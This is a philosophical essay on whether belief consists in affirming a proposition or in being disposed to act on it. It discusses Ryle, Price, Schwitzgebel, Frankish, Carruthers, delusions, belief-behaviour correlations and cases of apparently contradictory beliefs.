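A completely paralysed woman can believe that the house is on fire but do nothing about it. A defender of the action account can easily explain this case, because a disposition can be present when something prevents it from showing, and the woman would leave the house if she could move. This answer works less well for the "weather watchers" imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson, who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. We can't say what a weather watcher would do if she were free to move, because she never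 had the ability to move. Engel finds it unbelievable that a belief could make no difference at all to a creature's psychology. But a weather watcher's beliefs may affect what she hopes, feels and concludes without affecting what she does.

People also hide their opinions. Hacker mentions someone who has sworn to keep a belief secret, and people in Stalin's Russia who found it wise to speak and act as if Stalin were benevolent. These cases refute the simple account, but the formula with desires can explain them. If a man wants to stay alive and believes that the police are listening, praising Stalin would satisfy his desires whether or not Stalin was benevolent, so the praise doesn't show that he believes Stalin was. Price gives the similar example of King Canute, who ordered the tide to go back because he didn't believe his courtiers when they told him that he ruled the sea. Price complains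 that we can describe Canute as acting either as if he ruled the sea or as if he did not. But Canute wanted to show that the courtiers were wrong, and giving the order would achieve that only if they were wrong.

Beliefs that don't bear on anything one does are more troublesome. Price believed, on the authority of geologists, that there was once a land-bridge where the Straits of Dover are now, but he had never had occasion to act on this belief. If the land-bridge makes no difference to whether he gets what he wants, his actions will satisfy his desires equally well whether or not it existed. Taken literally, the formula then implies that he believes both that there was a land-bridge and that there wasn't. Ramsey's test for the chicken, which requires behaviour to be useful if and only if the proposition is true, would imply that he believes neither.

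The defender can say that Price would act on the belief in other circumstances. If he were a palaeontologist, for example, he might look for the fossils of land animals on the sea-bed outside Dover Harbour. Price replies that, since he never became a palaeontologist, on this account nobody could have found out that he had the belief, not even himself, yet he was quite sure that he had it. The defender could avoid this objection by counting words as conduct, so that a quiz contestant who wants the prize and answers that Britain was once joined to the Continent is acting on what she believes. But then everything Juliet says in favour of equality counts too, and the defender can no longer hold that only her other conduct matters.

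### Adding feelings and inferences

Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made the dispositional account well known, applied it to speech, thought and feeling as well as deeds. Some dispositions show in only one way, as solubility shows in dissolving. Others, which philosophers call multi-track, show in several. A hard object, for example, resists pressure, scratches softer things and makes a sound when struck. Ryle's example is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells herself and others so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She is also prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Her actions depend on her desires too. Engel notes that if she wanted her worst enemy dead, she might advise him to step onto the ice.

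Ramsey came to a similar view by the end of his life. In a passage Morelli quotes, he calls a belief a disposition to make a certain kind of judgement on suitable occasions and to behave in certain ways.

In a later Gifford Lecture, Price calls belief a "multiform disposition". It shows in actions, but also in hope and fear, in surprise, and above all in inferences. His example is a man who says at two o'clock that the front quadrangle is square. Two minutes later he walks round it and is not at all surprised to find one side three yards longer than another. Unless he was half asleep, we would doubt that he believed what he said. Believers often draw such inferences without noticing. If Price believes that a colleague left for New York the day before yesterday, he is surprised to meet him in Oxford this evening, though he never consciously worked out that the man couldn't be back yet.

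Schwitzgebel's list for the belief that there is beer in the fridge is also mixed. It includes going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprise when there is none, silently saying that there is beer there, and concluding that there is beer in the house. He holds that no single item is necessary or sufficient. Some failures don't count against the belief, as when Joe keeps quiet about his beer because he is stingy or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel thinks we excuse such failures when they occur only in a narrow range of circumstances and we expect the person to fit the pattern otherwise. Juliet's bias is not confined in this way, which is another reason it is hard to excuse her.

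With these additions, the account fits the case of the weather watchers, who feel surprise and draw conclusions even though they can't act, and that of Price's belief about the land-bridge. It also fits the case of the woman who counts the silver after her brother's visits better than the affirmation account does. She can believe that he stole from her without assenting to it, because she shows most of the signs of that belief.

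The additions are a partial concession to the affirmation account. Price accepts that assenting is a real mental event, that it often begins a belief, and that it is quite strong evidence of one. He even says that, if we are very indulgent, we can treat the older theory's error as mostly a matter of idiom. Anyone who says that the weather watchers have beliefs has also given up the claim that a believer must be disposed to act. But for both Price and Schwitzgebel, affirmation is one sign of belief among others, and the rest of a person's life can outweigh it. The concession matters most for Juliet. On the pure action account, what she tells herself about the races has no bearing on whether she believes in equality, while on the broader account it is a good but inconclusive reason to say that she does.

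### Hacker's case that belief is not a disposition

Hacker thinks all these accounts start from a mistake. When we speak of people's dispositions, we usually mean lasting traits, such as timidity or irritability. We describe these by what the person tends to do or feel, whereas we describe a belief by what the believer takes to be so. People can believe something for two minutes and then forget it without having acted on it, but nobody has a cheerful disposition for two minutes, or a timid one that never shows. Saying that a man snapped at his colleague because he is irritable means that this is typical of him, while saying that he went to the station because he believed his friend was on the 12.53 gives his reason for going. Beliefs are also right or wrong, unlike traits such as irritability.

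Price and Schwitzgebel use "disposition" for any tendency that we can express in conditional statements, however short-lived. Price, for example, counted the stickiness of hot sealing wax. Hacker uses the word in a different sense, so they can accept much of what he says. He anticipates this reply and argues separately that belief is not a tendency to act as if something were true.

One of his arguments concerns what people can say about themselves. "It isn't raining, but I believe that it is" is a kind of contradiction. "It isn't raining, but I tend to behave as if it were" is not, though we would want to know why the speaker behaves that way. If believing were simply having the tendency, the two remarks should sound equally odd. The difference can be explained on the broader account, where believing that it is raining normally includes being ready to affirm that it is, and someone who has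 just denied it doesn't seem ready to. A defender of the pure account can't give this explanation, so she has another reason to include affirmation.

Hacker also argues that a person is liable to act as if *p* because she believes that *p*, so her belief can't consist in that liability. Engel favours a functionalist version of the account, which avoids this objection. On this view, a belief is a state that could cause actions, together with the person's desires and other beliefs, and we identify it by what it would cause. The belief then does explain why she is liable to act in certain ways. But this answer gives up the simple claim that to believe is to be disposed to act, since the belief is now the state that explains the disposition.

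### Is action more basic than speech?

Defenders of the affirmation account sometimes argue that only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are intelligent enough to be beliefs, and that the states behind the rest of our conduct are more like reflexes. Marley-Payne tries to show that the two kinds of state are much more alike than this, because conscious judgements often ignore evidence and conduct often follows it closely. In one of his examples, Rich keeps saying that there is nothing wrong with eating meat however much people tell him about slaughterhouses, and would change his mind only if he visited one. In another, Bob, a baseball fielder, can't say where the ball will land, but he sees it in the air and runs to the right place. Marley-Payne also cites an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in which basketball experts predicted the result of a game less accurately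 if they first had to analyse their reasons.

He makes a similar point about inference. If someone asks you for a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y, you may not think of one, though you know how to spell "deny". So we don't always make the inferences we should from things we can say. The states that guide our actions can also combine with other information, even when they conflict with what we say. Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed and tells everyone that he will go round, then drives towards the bridge from habit. He may take his dry cleaning because the cleaner's is on the old route, which suggests that his behaviour is more than a reflex.

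Marley-Payne thinks that any sufficiently intelligent state that guides action is a belief, because we ascribe beliefs in order to predict, explain and influence what people do. He counts assertion as an action, so the states behind Ben's announcements and his driving are both beliefs. On this view, speech is still evidence of what a person believes, but it has no special authority.

In a comment on the paper, Schwitzgebel agrees with its conclusion but thinks a defender of the affirmation account could still argue that judgements respond to reasons much more than habits do. His own argument is that "belief" is a central word in philosophy and in how we understand ourselves, so we should use it for what matters most, and that how we live matters more than what we say. This is a recommendation about how to use the word, and someone who mainly wants to know which side Juliet will take in a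 debate could reasonably recommend a different use.

Keith Frankish, another commentator, objects to dividing the states into those that guide speech and those that guide other conduct. Juliet's belief in equality may lead her to campaign for fairer grading, and her bias may lead her to remark that a particular student isn't very bright. Frankish thinks the difference is that her egalitarian belief guides her when she consciously recalls it, and her bias guides her when she doesn't. He calls them reflective and non-reflective beliefs, and suggests they belong to two separate systems of reasoning. The distinction is useful in practice because argument is more likely to change a reflective belief than a non-reflective one.

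Marley-Payne replies that two systems are too few. People's snap judgements can conflict with their considered ones, and their mental images with what they can put into words. He prefers to treat belief as relative to a task. Relative to telling people his route, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, and relative to driving to work, he believes that it is open. This fits every conflict, but it weakens Marley-Payne's own reason for tying belief to action. He wanted beliefs to help us predict what people will do across a range of situations, and a belief that Ben has only when he drives to work is little help in predicting what he will do anywhere else.

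## How a conscious judgement comes to guide conduct, and how it can fail to

People's beliefs mostly stay the same from one task to the next, though we might expect them to vary a good deal if belief were relative to a task, as Marley-Payne suggests. When Schwitzgebel hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of the department, that one remark is enough for him to start taking both his questions and his forms to John. It also changes what he infers, such as that John will have less time for teaching.

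Judging that John is the head takes a moment, but it may change a person's conduct for years, so something must persist. The simplest explanation is that the judgement leaves a belief in memory, which affects what the person does whenever it is relevant, without any effort. This seems right for much of what people learn by seeing or hearing. But some philosophers think that a conclusion reached by reflection affects what someone does only if she plays an active part.

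### Opinions, acceptances and superbeliefs

Daniel Dennett distinguished beliefs, which a creature can have without language, from opinions, which depend on language. A dog that expects its dinner has a belief, while someone who has concluded from the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad has an opinion. According to Frankish, in *Mind and Supermind*, Dennett traced many philosophical mistakes about belief to a failure to separate the two, but gave opinion little part in guiding action. This view would explain why Kaipeng trembles, but not how anybody ever gives up meat or changes career because of an argument.

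Cohen's idea of acceptance, a decision to take a proposition as a premise, helps fill this gap. *Superbelief and the supermind* (Frankish, 2004) describes a lawyer, Ally, who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent, without believing it. She builds her case on his innocence, but she might not rely on it if a friend asked whether to lend him money.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that it can be reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. In his example, he is equally confident that a chair and a tall ladder are in good condition, and would bet on either at the same odds. He takes the chair's condition for granted when he thinks of sitting on it, but doesn't do the same with the ladder when he is about to climb it.

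The difference could come from the stakes alone. Suppose he is 99.9 per cent sure that each is sound, and he counts the nuisance of checking as a loss of 1, a collapse of the chair as a loss of 100, and a collapse of the ladder as a loss of 10,000. If he doesn't check, his expected loss is 0.1 with the chair and 10 with the ladder, so only the ladder is worth checking. But hardly anybody does this sum before sitting down. Someone who accepts that a chair is sound ignores the small chance that it isn't, which saves her a lot of thought. Ignoring that chance can be sensible for a chair but reckless for a ladder, even if she is equally confident in both.

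Frankish combines these ideas in a theory with two levels. Basic beliefs are non-conscious, come in degrees, and form without our doing anything. They are roughly what the action account describes. A superbelief is conscious and all-or-nothing, and a person forms it by making up her mind. It is a policy of using the proposition as a premise in conscious reasoning, and so a kind of acceptance. In *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances*, Frankish (2011) explains that it differs from Ally's professional attitude to her client because people typically adopt a superbelief to get at the truth, and they don't restrict it to one part of their lives.

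On this theory, a superbelief affects conduct through basic desires. Suppose Schwitzgebel has a form to hand in the day after he hears the news. He asks himself who has to sign it, takes "John is the head" as a premise, and concludes that he should go to John. He then goes because he has a strong, possibly unconscious, desire to act on the policies he has adopted. If this happens often enough, he acquires the matching basic belief and turns towards John's office without thinking. Until then, he can still go to the office looking for Georgia when he is distracted, because he still has his old basic belief.

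A superbelief needs attention to guide conduct. Frankish (2014), in *Are Delusions Acceptances?*, says that an acceptance doesn't guide routine behaviour automatically; the person has to notice what she is doing and deliberately bring it into line with what she has accepted. Even when she notices, other desires may be stronger. He compares this to the effort it takes to live by a moral principle.

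The reviewer of *Mind and Supermind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the features of belief fall so neatly into two groups. We can consciously feel more sure of some things than of others, and notice our confidence in a claim fall as we hear evidence against it and recover when we think of a rebuttal. We also say what people unconsciously believe without mentioning degrees of belief.

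The reviewer also raises a familiar problem for any theory on which high confidence is enough for all-or-nothing belief. Suppose an author is 99 per cent sure of each of 300 independent statements in her book. If she may use each one as a premise, she may conclude that the book contains no mistakes. But by her own estimate the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Frankish answers that we have to accept the tension, because our idea of rationality includes incompatible requirements.

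These objections count against the claim that every belief belongs to one level or the other. They are weaker against the explanation of how a reflective conclusion guides conduct, which requires only that people sometimes adopt a premise and stick to it.

### Does making up one's mind produce a belief?

In *Belief and Knowledge*, which summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts much of Frankish's analysis but draws a more radical conclusion. His example is a juror who reflects on the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. She thereby commits herself to thinking, reasoning and acting on the assumption that he is. Because a commitment to do something is an intention, Carruthers argues that in many such cases the person has formed an intention rather than a belief.

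Her commitment can affect her conduct in two ways. Suppose the foreman asks for her vote the next morning. The question may remind her that she intends to treat the defendant as guilty, just as seeing a postbox may remind someone to post a letter, and so she votes to convict. Or it may remind her of making up her mind the previous afternoon. She then comes to believe that she believes he is guilty, and votes to convict because she wants to be consistent.

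Carruthers denies that either explanation involves a belief that the defendant is guilty. When the juror acts on her intention, he says, the state that moves her has the wrong "direction of fit". A belief should be changed to fit the world, whereas an intention is carried out by changing the world to fit it. When the juror relies on her memory, the state that moves her has the wrong content, because it is a belief about her own mind and not about the defendant. On Carruthers's view, this belief will often be false, because she thinks she believes that the defendant is guilty when she has only decided to proceed as if he were.

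Frankish also thinks that the juror has adopted a policy, but he calls it a belief. He could defend this usage by pointing out that her policy depends on the facts in a way that Ally's does not. If a reliable witness places the defendant in another city, the juror ought to stop assuming that he is guilty, just as she ought to drop a belief. Ally can go on accepting that her client is innocent however strong the evidence against him looks. But Carruthers can reply that many intentions depend on facts. Someone who intends to catch the 9.10 train ought to give up the intention when she learns that the train isn't running. Similarly, the juror adopted her policy to reason from truths, so she should abandon it when it no longer serves that purpose, but it can still be an intention.

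Carruthers's point about content is more doubtful. Paul Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, observes that someone who believes that she believes something will be disposed to act on it and to fit her other beliefs around it. If the juror is disposed to vote, argue and worry as if the defendant were guilty, she meets the conditions of the action account, and it doesn't seem to matter that these dispositions rest on a belief about herself. Carruthers would need to show that this belief has different effects from a belief about the defendant. It may guide her conduct only because she wants to be consistent. If she stopped caring about consistency, believing that she believes he is guilty would no longer lead her to convict, whereas believing he is guilty still would, as long as she wanted guilty people to go to prison.

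The rest of the disagreement is largely about the word "belief", but it matters for the affirmation account. If Carruthers is right, some of the events it treats as central cases of believing are cases of forming an intention. Even if Frankish is right, the belief a person has formed needs further desires and some attention before it affects what she does.

Carruthers says that this happens in many cases, but not all. He counts memories of both general facts and particular events as beliefs. Schwitzgebel learned from a colleague that John was the head of the department and remembered it, rather than weighing the evidence and making up his mind. This suggests that people's conduct should fail to match what they affirm mainly when they have argued themselves into a conclusion, as Kaipeng and Juliet did. But people can also fail to act on things they have been told.

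### When nothing brings the judgement to mind

Ben, who drives towards the closed bridge from habit, is an example. In Schwitzgebel's version of his story, he learns of the closure from an email and realises at once that he will have to go another way. Yet he drives to the bridge, perhaps smacks himself on the forehead when he sees it, and does the same thing the next day. He is only thirty, so age doesn't explain it. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the cleaner's.

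Habit can explain Ben's driving better than it can explain his decision about the dry cleaning. Deciding who will run which errand is conscious reasoning, and Ben's superbelief about the bridge should serve as a premise in it. He doesn't use the premise because it doesn't occur to him. As Noordhof explains Frankish's view, someone can have a policy of using a premise and still leave it out when she forgets it or doesn't see that it is relevant.

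The case also fits Carruthers's idea that an intention needs something to prompt it. In *The Will*, Carruthers notes that neuroscientists often study intentions as "prospective memory", which is memory for what one is going to do. Ben's prospective memory seems to fail in an ordinary way. The junction where he should turn off looks the same as ever, and it prompts the turn he always makes. Nothing on the road reminds him of the email until he gets to the bridge, and by then he has gone too far.

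We can check this explanation by asking what would help him. A note on the steering wheel would probably send him the right way, whether or not we say he knows, as he sets off, that the bridge is shut. More evidence that it is shut wouldn't help, because he doesn't doubt it. If he had thought the email was a hoax, he would need that evidence instead of the note. A note would help Juliet less. It might persuade her to reread an essay, but it wouldn't change which students look bright to her.

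A person can have plenty of reminders of a fact and still not have fully absorbed it. Noordhof repeats an example of Amy Kind's, in which someone whose partner has just died hears a noise in the next room and for a moment takes it to be her partner. We wouldn't conclude that she doesn't believe her partner is dead. Her lapse lasts a few seconds and ends in a painful correction, while Juliet's low expectations of black students persist through years of good essays from them.

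### When the affirmation stays isolated

Ben corrects himself as soon as he sees the bridge. But some people with delusions repeatedly affirm a proposition and do very little about it, even with the evidence they need to act on it in front of them. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced somebody close to them. Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, describes how a man who thinks this about his wife can be friendly and even flirtatious with the supposed impostor, and do nothing to get his original wife back. So Smithies's Karl, who doesn't call the police about the impostor in his house, is less far-fetched than he sounds. People with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. Frankish notes that one early patient arranged a funeral, but most do not.

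Philosophers disagree about whether such people believe what they say. Gregory Currie thinks they don't. His case, as Wilkinson (2013) sets it out in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, is that people don't form delusions based on evidence or give them up when they meet contrary evidence, and that delusions don't fully guide what they do, infer and feel. Currie suggests that the patient is imagining that his wife is an impostor and mistakes this for believing it. This would explain how he can live with the contradiction, since we often imagine things that conflict with what we believe. Someone in a dentist's chair can imagine being on a beach without any tendency to doubt where she is.

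On Currie's view, the patient only imagines that his wife is missing, but he believes that he believes it. Noordhof argues that this brings back the original puzzle. If the man takes himself to believe that his wife is missing, he should worry about her and notice the conflict with his other beliefs. If something distracts him from the conflict, it could just as well distract somebody who really did have contradictory beliefs. Currie also needs to explain why the man mistakes this imagining for a belief, but not the others he has during the day.

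Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defend the view that delusions are beliefs. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Doxasticism*, takes up their point that a belief has its typical effects only in standard circumstances. A state that would have few of those effects even in good conditions may not be a belief. But a person may have a real belief whose effects are always blocked by their circumstances. Bortolotti gives examples of such obstacles. Many people with delusions are also depressed, or have lost much of their motivation or emotional response, and their surroundings can discourage them from acting.

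Defenders also point out that many delusions affect conduct. Bortolotti mentions people with delusions of persecution who move house several times to escape spying neighbours, or cut off contact with friends to protect them. Wilkinson reports that 18 per cent of cases of Capgras delusion lead to violence against the supposed impostor. This shows that the delusion can move people to act, but not how many of the other patients believe it. Someone could be certain that a stranger had taken his wife's place and still not hit the stranger. It would be more useful to know how many patients look for the missing person, since most of us would do that.

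Bortolotti also argues that the critics' standards are too high. Plenty of people hold on to scientific or religious views against the evidence, or fail to act on them, and we still say that they believe them. If such failures meant that a delusion is not a belief, these views would not be beliefs either. Wilkinson accepts a conclusion of this kind. He applies Marcus's version of the action account and infers that some patients don't believe what they sincerely say. On his view, they would have to withdraw the claim to believe it, just as people withdraw a claim to know something that turns out to be false. His argument will persuade only those who already think that an account of belief may overrule our ordinary ways of talking.

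Frankish suggests that delusions may be acceptances. A man might adopt the policy of arguing, reasoning and sometimes acting as if his wife were an impostor, but care more about keeping his home and avoiding a rift with his family than about following the policy through. This explains why the delusion shows mainly in what he says. It is harder to see why he would adopt the policy. Frankish thinks that someone with very strange experiences might find comfort in a simple way of making sense of them, however bizarre. Noordhof doubts that this explanation helps much with people who say they are dead. He thinks the natural answer is that they accept it because they take it to be true, which means they believe it.

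The appeal to unusual circumstances is the strongest reply to Currie, but it needs limits. As Schwitzgebel says about dispositions in general, we could save any claim if we were free to excuse every case that didn't fit it. With a particular patient, it would help to know what he does when his circumstances improve. Suppose his depression lifts but he still insists that his wife is missing. If he starts looking for her, the depression had probably stopped him before. If he carries on flirting with the woman in the kitchen, depression doesn't explain why he isn't searching, and there is more reason to say that he accepts the story without believing it.

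### How well stated beliefs predict behaviour

Psychologists have tried to measure how closely people's reported beliefs are related to what they do, usually as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if one is no help in predicting the other and 1 if the two go perfectly together. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, cite a synthesis of many meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The synthesis found an average correlation between belief and behaviour of 0.17, with 0.11 for health behaviour and 0.07 for behaviour that affects the environment.

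These correlations are small. If half of a group hold a belief and half do the thing that seems to go with it, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 58 or 59 in every 100 believers do it, compared with 41 or 42 in every 100 of the rest. With a correlation of 0.07, the figures are about 53 or 54 and 46 or 47. Individual studies vary. Knowledge about climate change correlates at 0.14 with environmentally friendly behaviour, and denial of climate change at 0.24, while the correlation between belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy and risky behaviour ranges from -0.04 to 0.20.

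The figures don't show that beliefs rarely guide what people do. What people do also depends on what they want and are able to do, and Granados Samayoa and Albarracín say that whether people follow health advice depends mainly on their access to health services. A man may stay away from a vaccination clinic because he is afraid of needles, whatever he thinks about vaccines. A belief that everyone in a study held also couldn't correlate with anything, even if it guided them all. Almost everybody, for example, believes that traffic is dangerous and looks before crossing the road. Surveys are also unlikely to cover some beliefs that guide people very reliably, such as Schwitzgebel's belief that John is the head of the department.

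Even so, the results are awkward for anyone who expects people to act on what they affirm. These studies mostly measure the beliefs that people report when asked, so the correlations roughly indicate how closely affirmation and conduct are related on matters about which people disagree. A defender of the action account may conclude that questionnaires are a poor way of finding out what people believe. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín reject that account for their own purposes, because defining belief as a disposition to act would assume the connection they want to investigate. They define a belief as a judgement of how probable it is that something exists, has a certain quality or leads to a certain outcome.

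Their own explanation is that a belief affects behaviour only if the person infers from it what to do. She is more likely to do so if she is trying to decide how to act than if she is only gathering information. The number of steps in the inference also matters. "Vaccinating will protect my family" is one step from making an appointment, "the vaccine is safe" is further, and "vaccines exist" is further still. They predict that a demanding task will interrupt a long chain of inference more easily than a short one, and that people can come to make familiar inferences automatically.

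This explains some of what Juliet fails to do. To get from the equality of the races to a fair mark, she has to infer that she has no reason to expect less of this student, that her surprise at the good essay is therefore no evidence against it, and that she should look at the mark again. She could easily miss a step with forty essays to grade by Monday. But if missed steps were the only problem, her belief in equality would have no effect on her marking, and her mistakes would be as likely to favour black students as to harm them. Her mistakes mostly harm them, so there must be another cause.

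## Whether a split between affirmation and conduct is a contradiction

A contrary belief might instead cause the split. If Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent than white people, that would explain why she marks her black students down. But she also sincerely affirms that the races are equally intelligent. Anyone who accepts both the affirmation account and the action account would have to say that she believes this and also believes the opposite, which looks like a contradiction.

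Suppose a man believes that the library is open on Sundays, because a friend told him so. He also believes that it isn't, because he once read the notice on the door, and he has never noticed the conflict. One of his beliefs must be false. But a neighbour can report that he has both beliefs without contradicting herself, just as she could report that he owns two watches showing different times. She would contradict herself only if she said that he believes the library is open on Sundays and that he does not believe it.

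If B stands for "he believes that" and *p* for "the library is open on Sundays", the neighbour's report is B*p* and B(not-*p*). The contradiction would be B*p* and not-B*p*. A newborn baby doesn't believe that the library is open on Sundays, but it doesn't believe that the library is closed then either, so not-B*p* is true of the baby and B(not-*p*) is false.

Affirming a proposition while acting as if it were false becomes a contradiction only if we add some claims about what belief is.

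### Five claims about Kaipeng

The argument is clearest with Kaipeng, the trembling Stoic.

1. Kaipeng affirms that death is not bad.
2. Kaipeng is disposed to act as if death were bad.
3. Anyone who affirms a proposition believes it.
4. Anyone who is disposed to act as if a proposition were true believes it.
5. Anyone who believes the negation of a proposition does not believe the proposition.

Claims 1 and 3 imply that Kaipeng believes death is not bad. Claims 2 and 4 imply that he believes death is bad, and claim 5 then implies that he does not believe death is not bad. He cannot both believe and not believe that death is not bad, so at least one of the five claims must be false.

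Claims 1 and 2 are consistent with each other. Kaipeng can go through the Stoics' arguments in his study and tremble on the battlefield the next morning. He can even tell himself that death is not bad while his hands are shaking. The contradiction must therefore come from adding claims 3, 4 and 5.

Someone who gives up claim 3 can hold that Kaipeng believes only that death is bad, while someone who gives up claim 4 can hold that he believes only that death is not bad. Smithies would take the second view, as would Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, who explain the trembling by something other than belief. Eric Marcus argues in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe* that a person who believes something must be able to assert it honestly. This supports the second view, because Kaipeng can't honestly assert that death is bad.

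Without claim 5, Kaipeng can have both beliefs. Darrell Rowbottom can keep all three general claims because he thinks a person's confidence may shift with the circumstances, so that Kaipeng never has both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel gives up both claims 3 and 4 because he thinks neither affirmation nor the rest of a person's conduct is enough for full belief. Albahari (2014) doubts that one answer fits every case. She suggests that the case of a person with a phobia who steps onto a glass platform may need a different answer from that of someone who merely hesitates.

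If "act" covers everything Kaipeng does, claim 2 is false, because he argues that death is not bad. He also assents to that view, and Ruth Barcan Marcus counted assent as an act. For claim 2 to be true, it has to mean that a great deal of his conduct fits with death being bad. Claim 4 must then mean that this much conduct is enough for belief, and its defender has to explain why the rest doesn't matter.

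### Believing what one rejects

David Hunter gives up claim 3. In *Alienated Belief* (2011), he adapts an idea that Harry Frankfurt applied to desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but wants not to want it, and feels that the desire is not really his own. Hunter thinks people can be alienated from their beliefs in a similar way.

Ouzilou (2017), in *Aliénation doxastique, contrôle et expressivité*, describes one of Hunter's examples, in which a mother concludes that her son takes drugs. He has become impulsive and unpredictable, his best friend is in prison for drug trafficking, and strange phone calls come in the middle of the night. She knows that her belief fits the evidence, but she wishes she were the kind of mother who would never believe this of her son, whatever the evidence.

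Unlike Kaipeng, the mother affirms the belief she objects to having. She affirms that her son takes drugs, so her affirmation and her conduct need not conflict. As Ouzilou explains, Hunter allows that people can reject their own beliefs for moral, practical or evidential reasons. Only evidential reasons fit Kaipeng, who thinks the Stoics have shown that death is not bad. Hunter's example of this kind is Descartes, whom he imagines unable really to believe that the truths of mathematics could have been different, although Descartes thinks he has the best of reasons to hold that God had power over them.

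Hunter defines belief much as the action account usually does, but he refers to the believer's plans and goals instead of her desires, and he includes how she reacts as well as how she acts. This lets him say that Kaipeng believes that death is bad and merely *judges* that it is not. As Schwitzgebel points out, the choice of verb matters. If Kaipeng believed that his own belief was false, he would in effect believe that death is not bad, and Hunter would have ascribed two contradictory beliefs to him.

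Schwitzgebel finds this view appealing. If he had to choose one belief for Juliet, he would choose the racist one, because it better fits how she treats people day to day. But he thinks Hunter leaves out too much, including the side a person would take in an argument and how she reasons when she stops to reflect.

Schwitzgebel also argues that rejecting a belief removes part of the disposition that Hunter identifies with it. Kaipeng presumably wants to accept truths and avoid falsehoods. If death were bad, accepting that it is would serve that goal, but he rejects the idea whenever he considers it. So, in at least this respect, he is not disposed to act in ways that would achieve his goals if death were bad. The same is true of anyone who judges her own belief to be false, so Schwitzgebel concludes that such beliefs are never complete.

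This shows that something is missing, but not yet that the gap is large enough to matter. Hunter could reply that a man who shows every other sign of a belief has it, just as a woman who keeps quiet about the beer in her fridge still believes it is there. The reply would work if Kaipeng's Stoicism were only a sentence he repeated now and then. But he has gone over the arguments many times, would presumably offer them to a frightened friend, and might teach them to his children. Hunter would have to set aside a large part of Kaipeng's conduct.

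### Believing both

In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) keeps versions of claims 3 and 4 but gives up claim 5. Her example is Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately throws a pinch over one's shoulder. As an adult, he knows that this is a superstition and that people often spill salt without harm. Yet whenever he spills some, he has a sense of doom and feels compelled to throw a pinch over his shoulder. In a self-destructive mood, he deliberately spills salt and skips the ritual.

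Gertler gives two sets of conditions and thinks each is roughly enough for a standing belief. A person believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark if she has endorsed this, stored it in memory and can readily recall it. A person believes that spilling salt brings bad luck if, other things being equal, she tries not to spill salt when she wants to avoid bad luck, tries to spill it when she wants bad luck, and is afraid when she thinks she has spilled some by accident. Nick meets the second set of conditions for the superstition and the first set for its negation. So he has two contradictory beliefs, and different facts about him account for each.

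She defends this by pointing out that beliefs often survive the discovery that the evidence is against them, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Parents remain sure that their children are innocent despite abundant evidence of guilt, and some philosophers judge that nobody has free will but can't shake the belief that what they have for lunch is up to them. The philosophers are the better comparison for Nick, who denies that spilled salt does any harm, because the parents presumably go on affirming what they believe, so their words and conduct agree.

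Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody can fully believe both a proposition and its negation, because the dispositions typical of one belief conflict with those typical of the other. Whether he is right depends on how many of the dispositions a believer needs. Suppose, to simplify, that twenty equally important dispositions are typical of believing that death is bad. Each has an opposite that is typical of believing that death is not bad, and nobody can have both a disposition and its opposite. Kaipeng has eleven of the first kind and nine of the second.

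If belief requires eleven signs, he believes only that death is bad, as Hunter would say. If it requires fifteen, he fully believes neither. If it requires eight, he believes both. On this model, Claim 5 must be true if belief requires more than half of the signs, but it can be false otherwise. Gertler's conditions are short lists, so a person can meet both.

Schwitzgebel also complains that it is confusing to be told that Juliet believes both things. He says that to understand the claim, we need to know how she acts as an egalitarian and how she doesn't, and that once we know this, nothing is gained by adding that she has both beliefs. He compares her to a computer that crashes only after printing, and says it would not help anyone to call that computer both reliable and unreliable. The complaint is fair when the claim comes without explanation, but Gertler explains which facts about Nick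 support each belief. The comparison also assumes part of what is in dispute. "Unreliable" means "not reliable", but believing that death is bad is the same as not believing the opposite only if claim 5 is true.

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, distinguishes philosophers who say that a person with both beliefs is simply irrational from those who say that her mind consists of fragments, each with its own set of beliefs. The fragment view suits the man with the library, who never thinks of his friend's remark and the notice at the same time. It suits Nick less well, since he can think "this is only a superstition" while he reaches for the salt. Schwitzgebel adds that if we take talk of parts literally, we have to explain how the parts communicate and how many of a person's other attitudes each part duplicates.

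### Can anybody believe an impossibility?

If Nick believes that spilling salt brings bad luck and also believes that it doesn't, he need not believe anything impossible, because believing each of two propositions is different from believing the single proposition that joins them with "and". The man in the library example would never accept that the library is both open and closed on Sundays.

Ruth Barcan Marcus relied on this distinction. She held that nobody can believe an impossibility but allowed that a person can have two beliefs that can't both be true, so her view doesn't by itself support claim 5. According to Mark Richard, in her last paper on the subject she presented her view as a proposal for revising our concept of belief, not as a description of the concept we have.

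One of her reasons was that if she had claimed that Tully was not Cicero, and then learned that these are two names for one man, she would say that she had been wrong to think she believed it, not that she had changed her mind. Olsson doubts that many people share this intuition, and finds it more natural to say that we had a false belief and have corrected it. Richard thinks the intuition undermines itself, because people who say "I only thought I believed it" are claiming to have had a belief about themselves. If nobody can believe that Tully is not Cicero, then when she thought she believed it, she was believing something impossible about herself.

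She also drew a parallel with knowledge, suggesting that a person can believe something only if it is possible, just as a person can know something only if it is true. Olsson finds the parallel elegant but says that elegance is weak evidence of truth.

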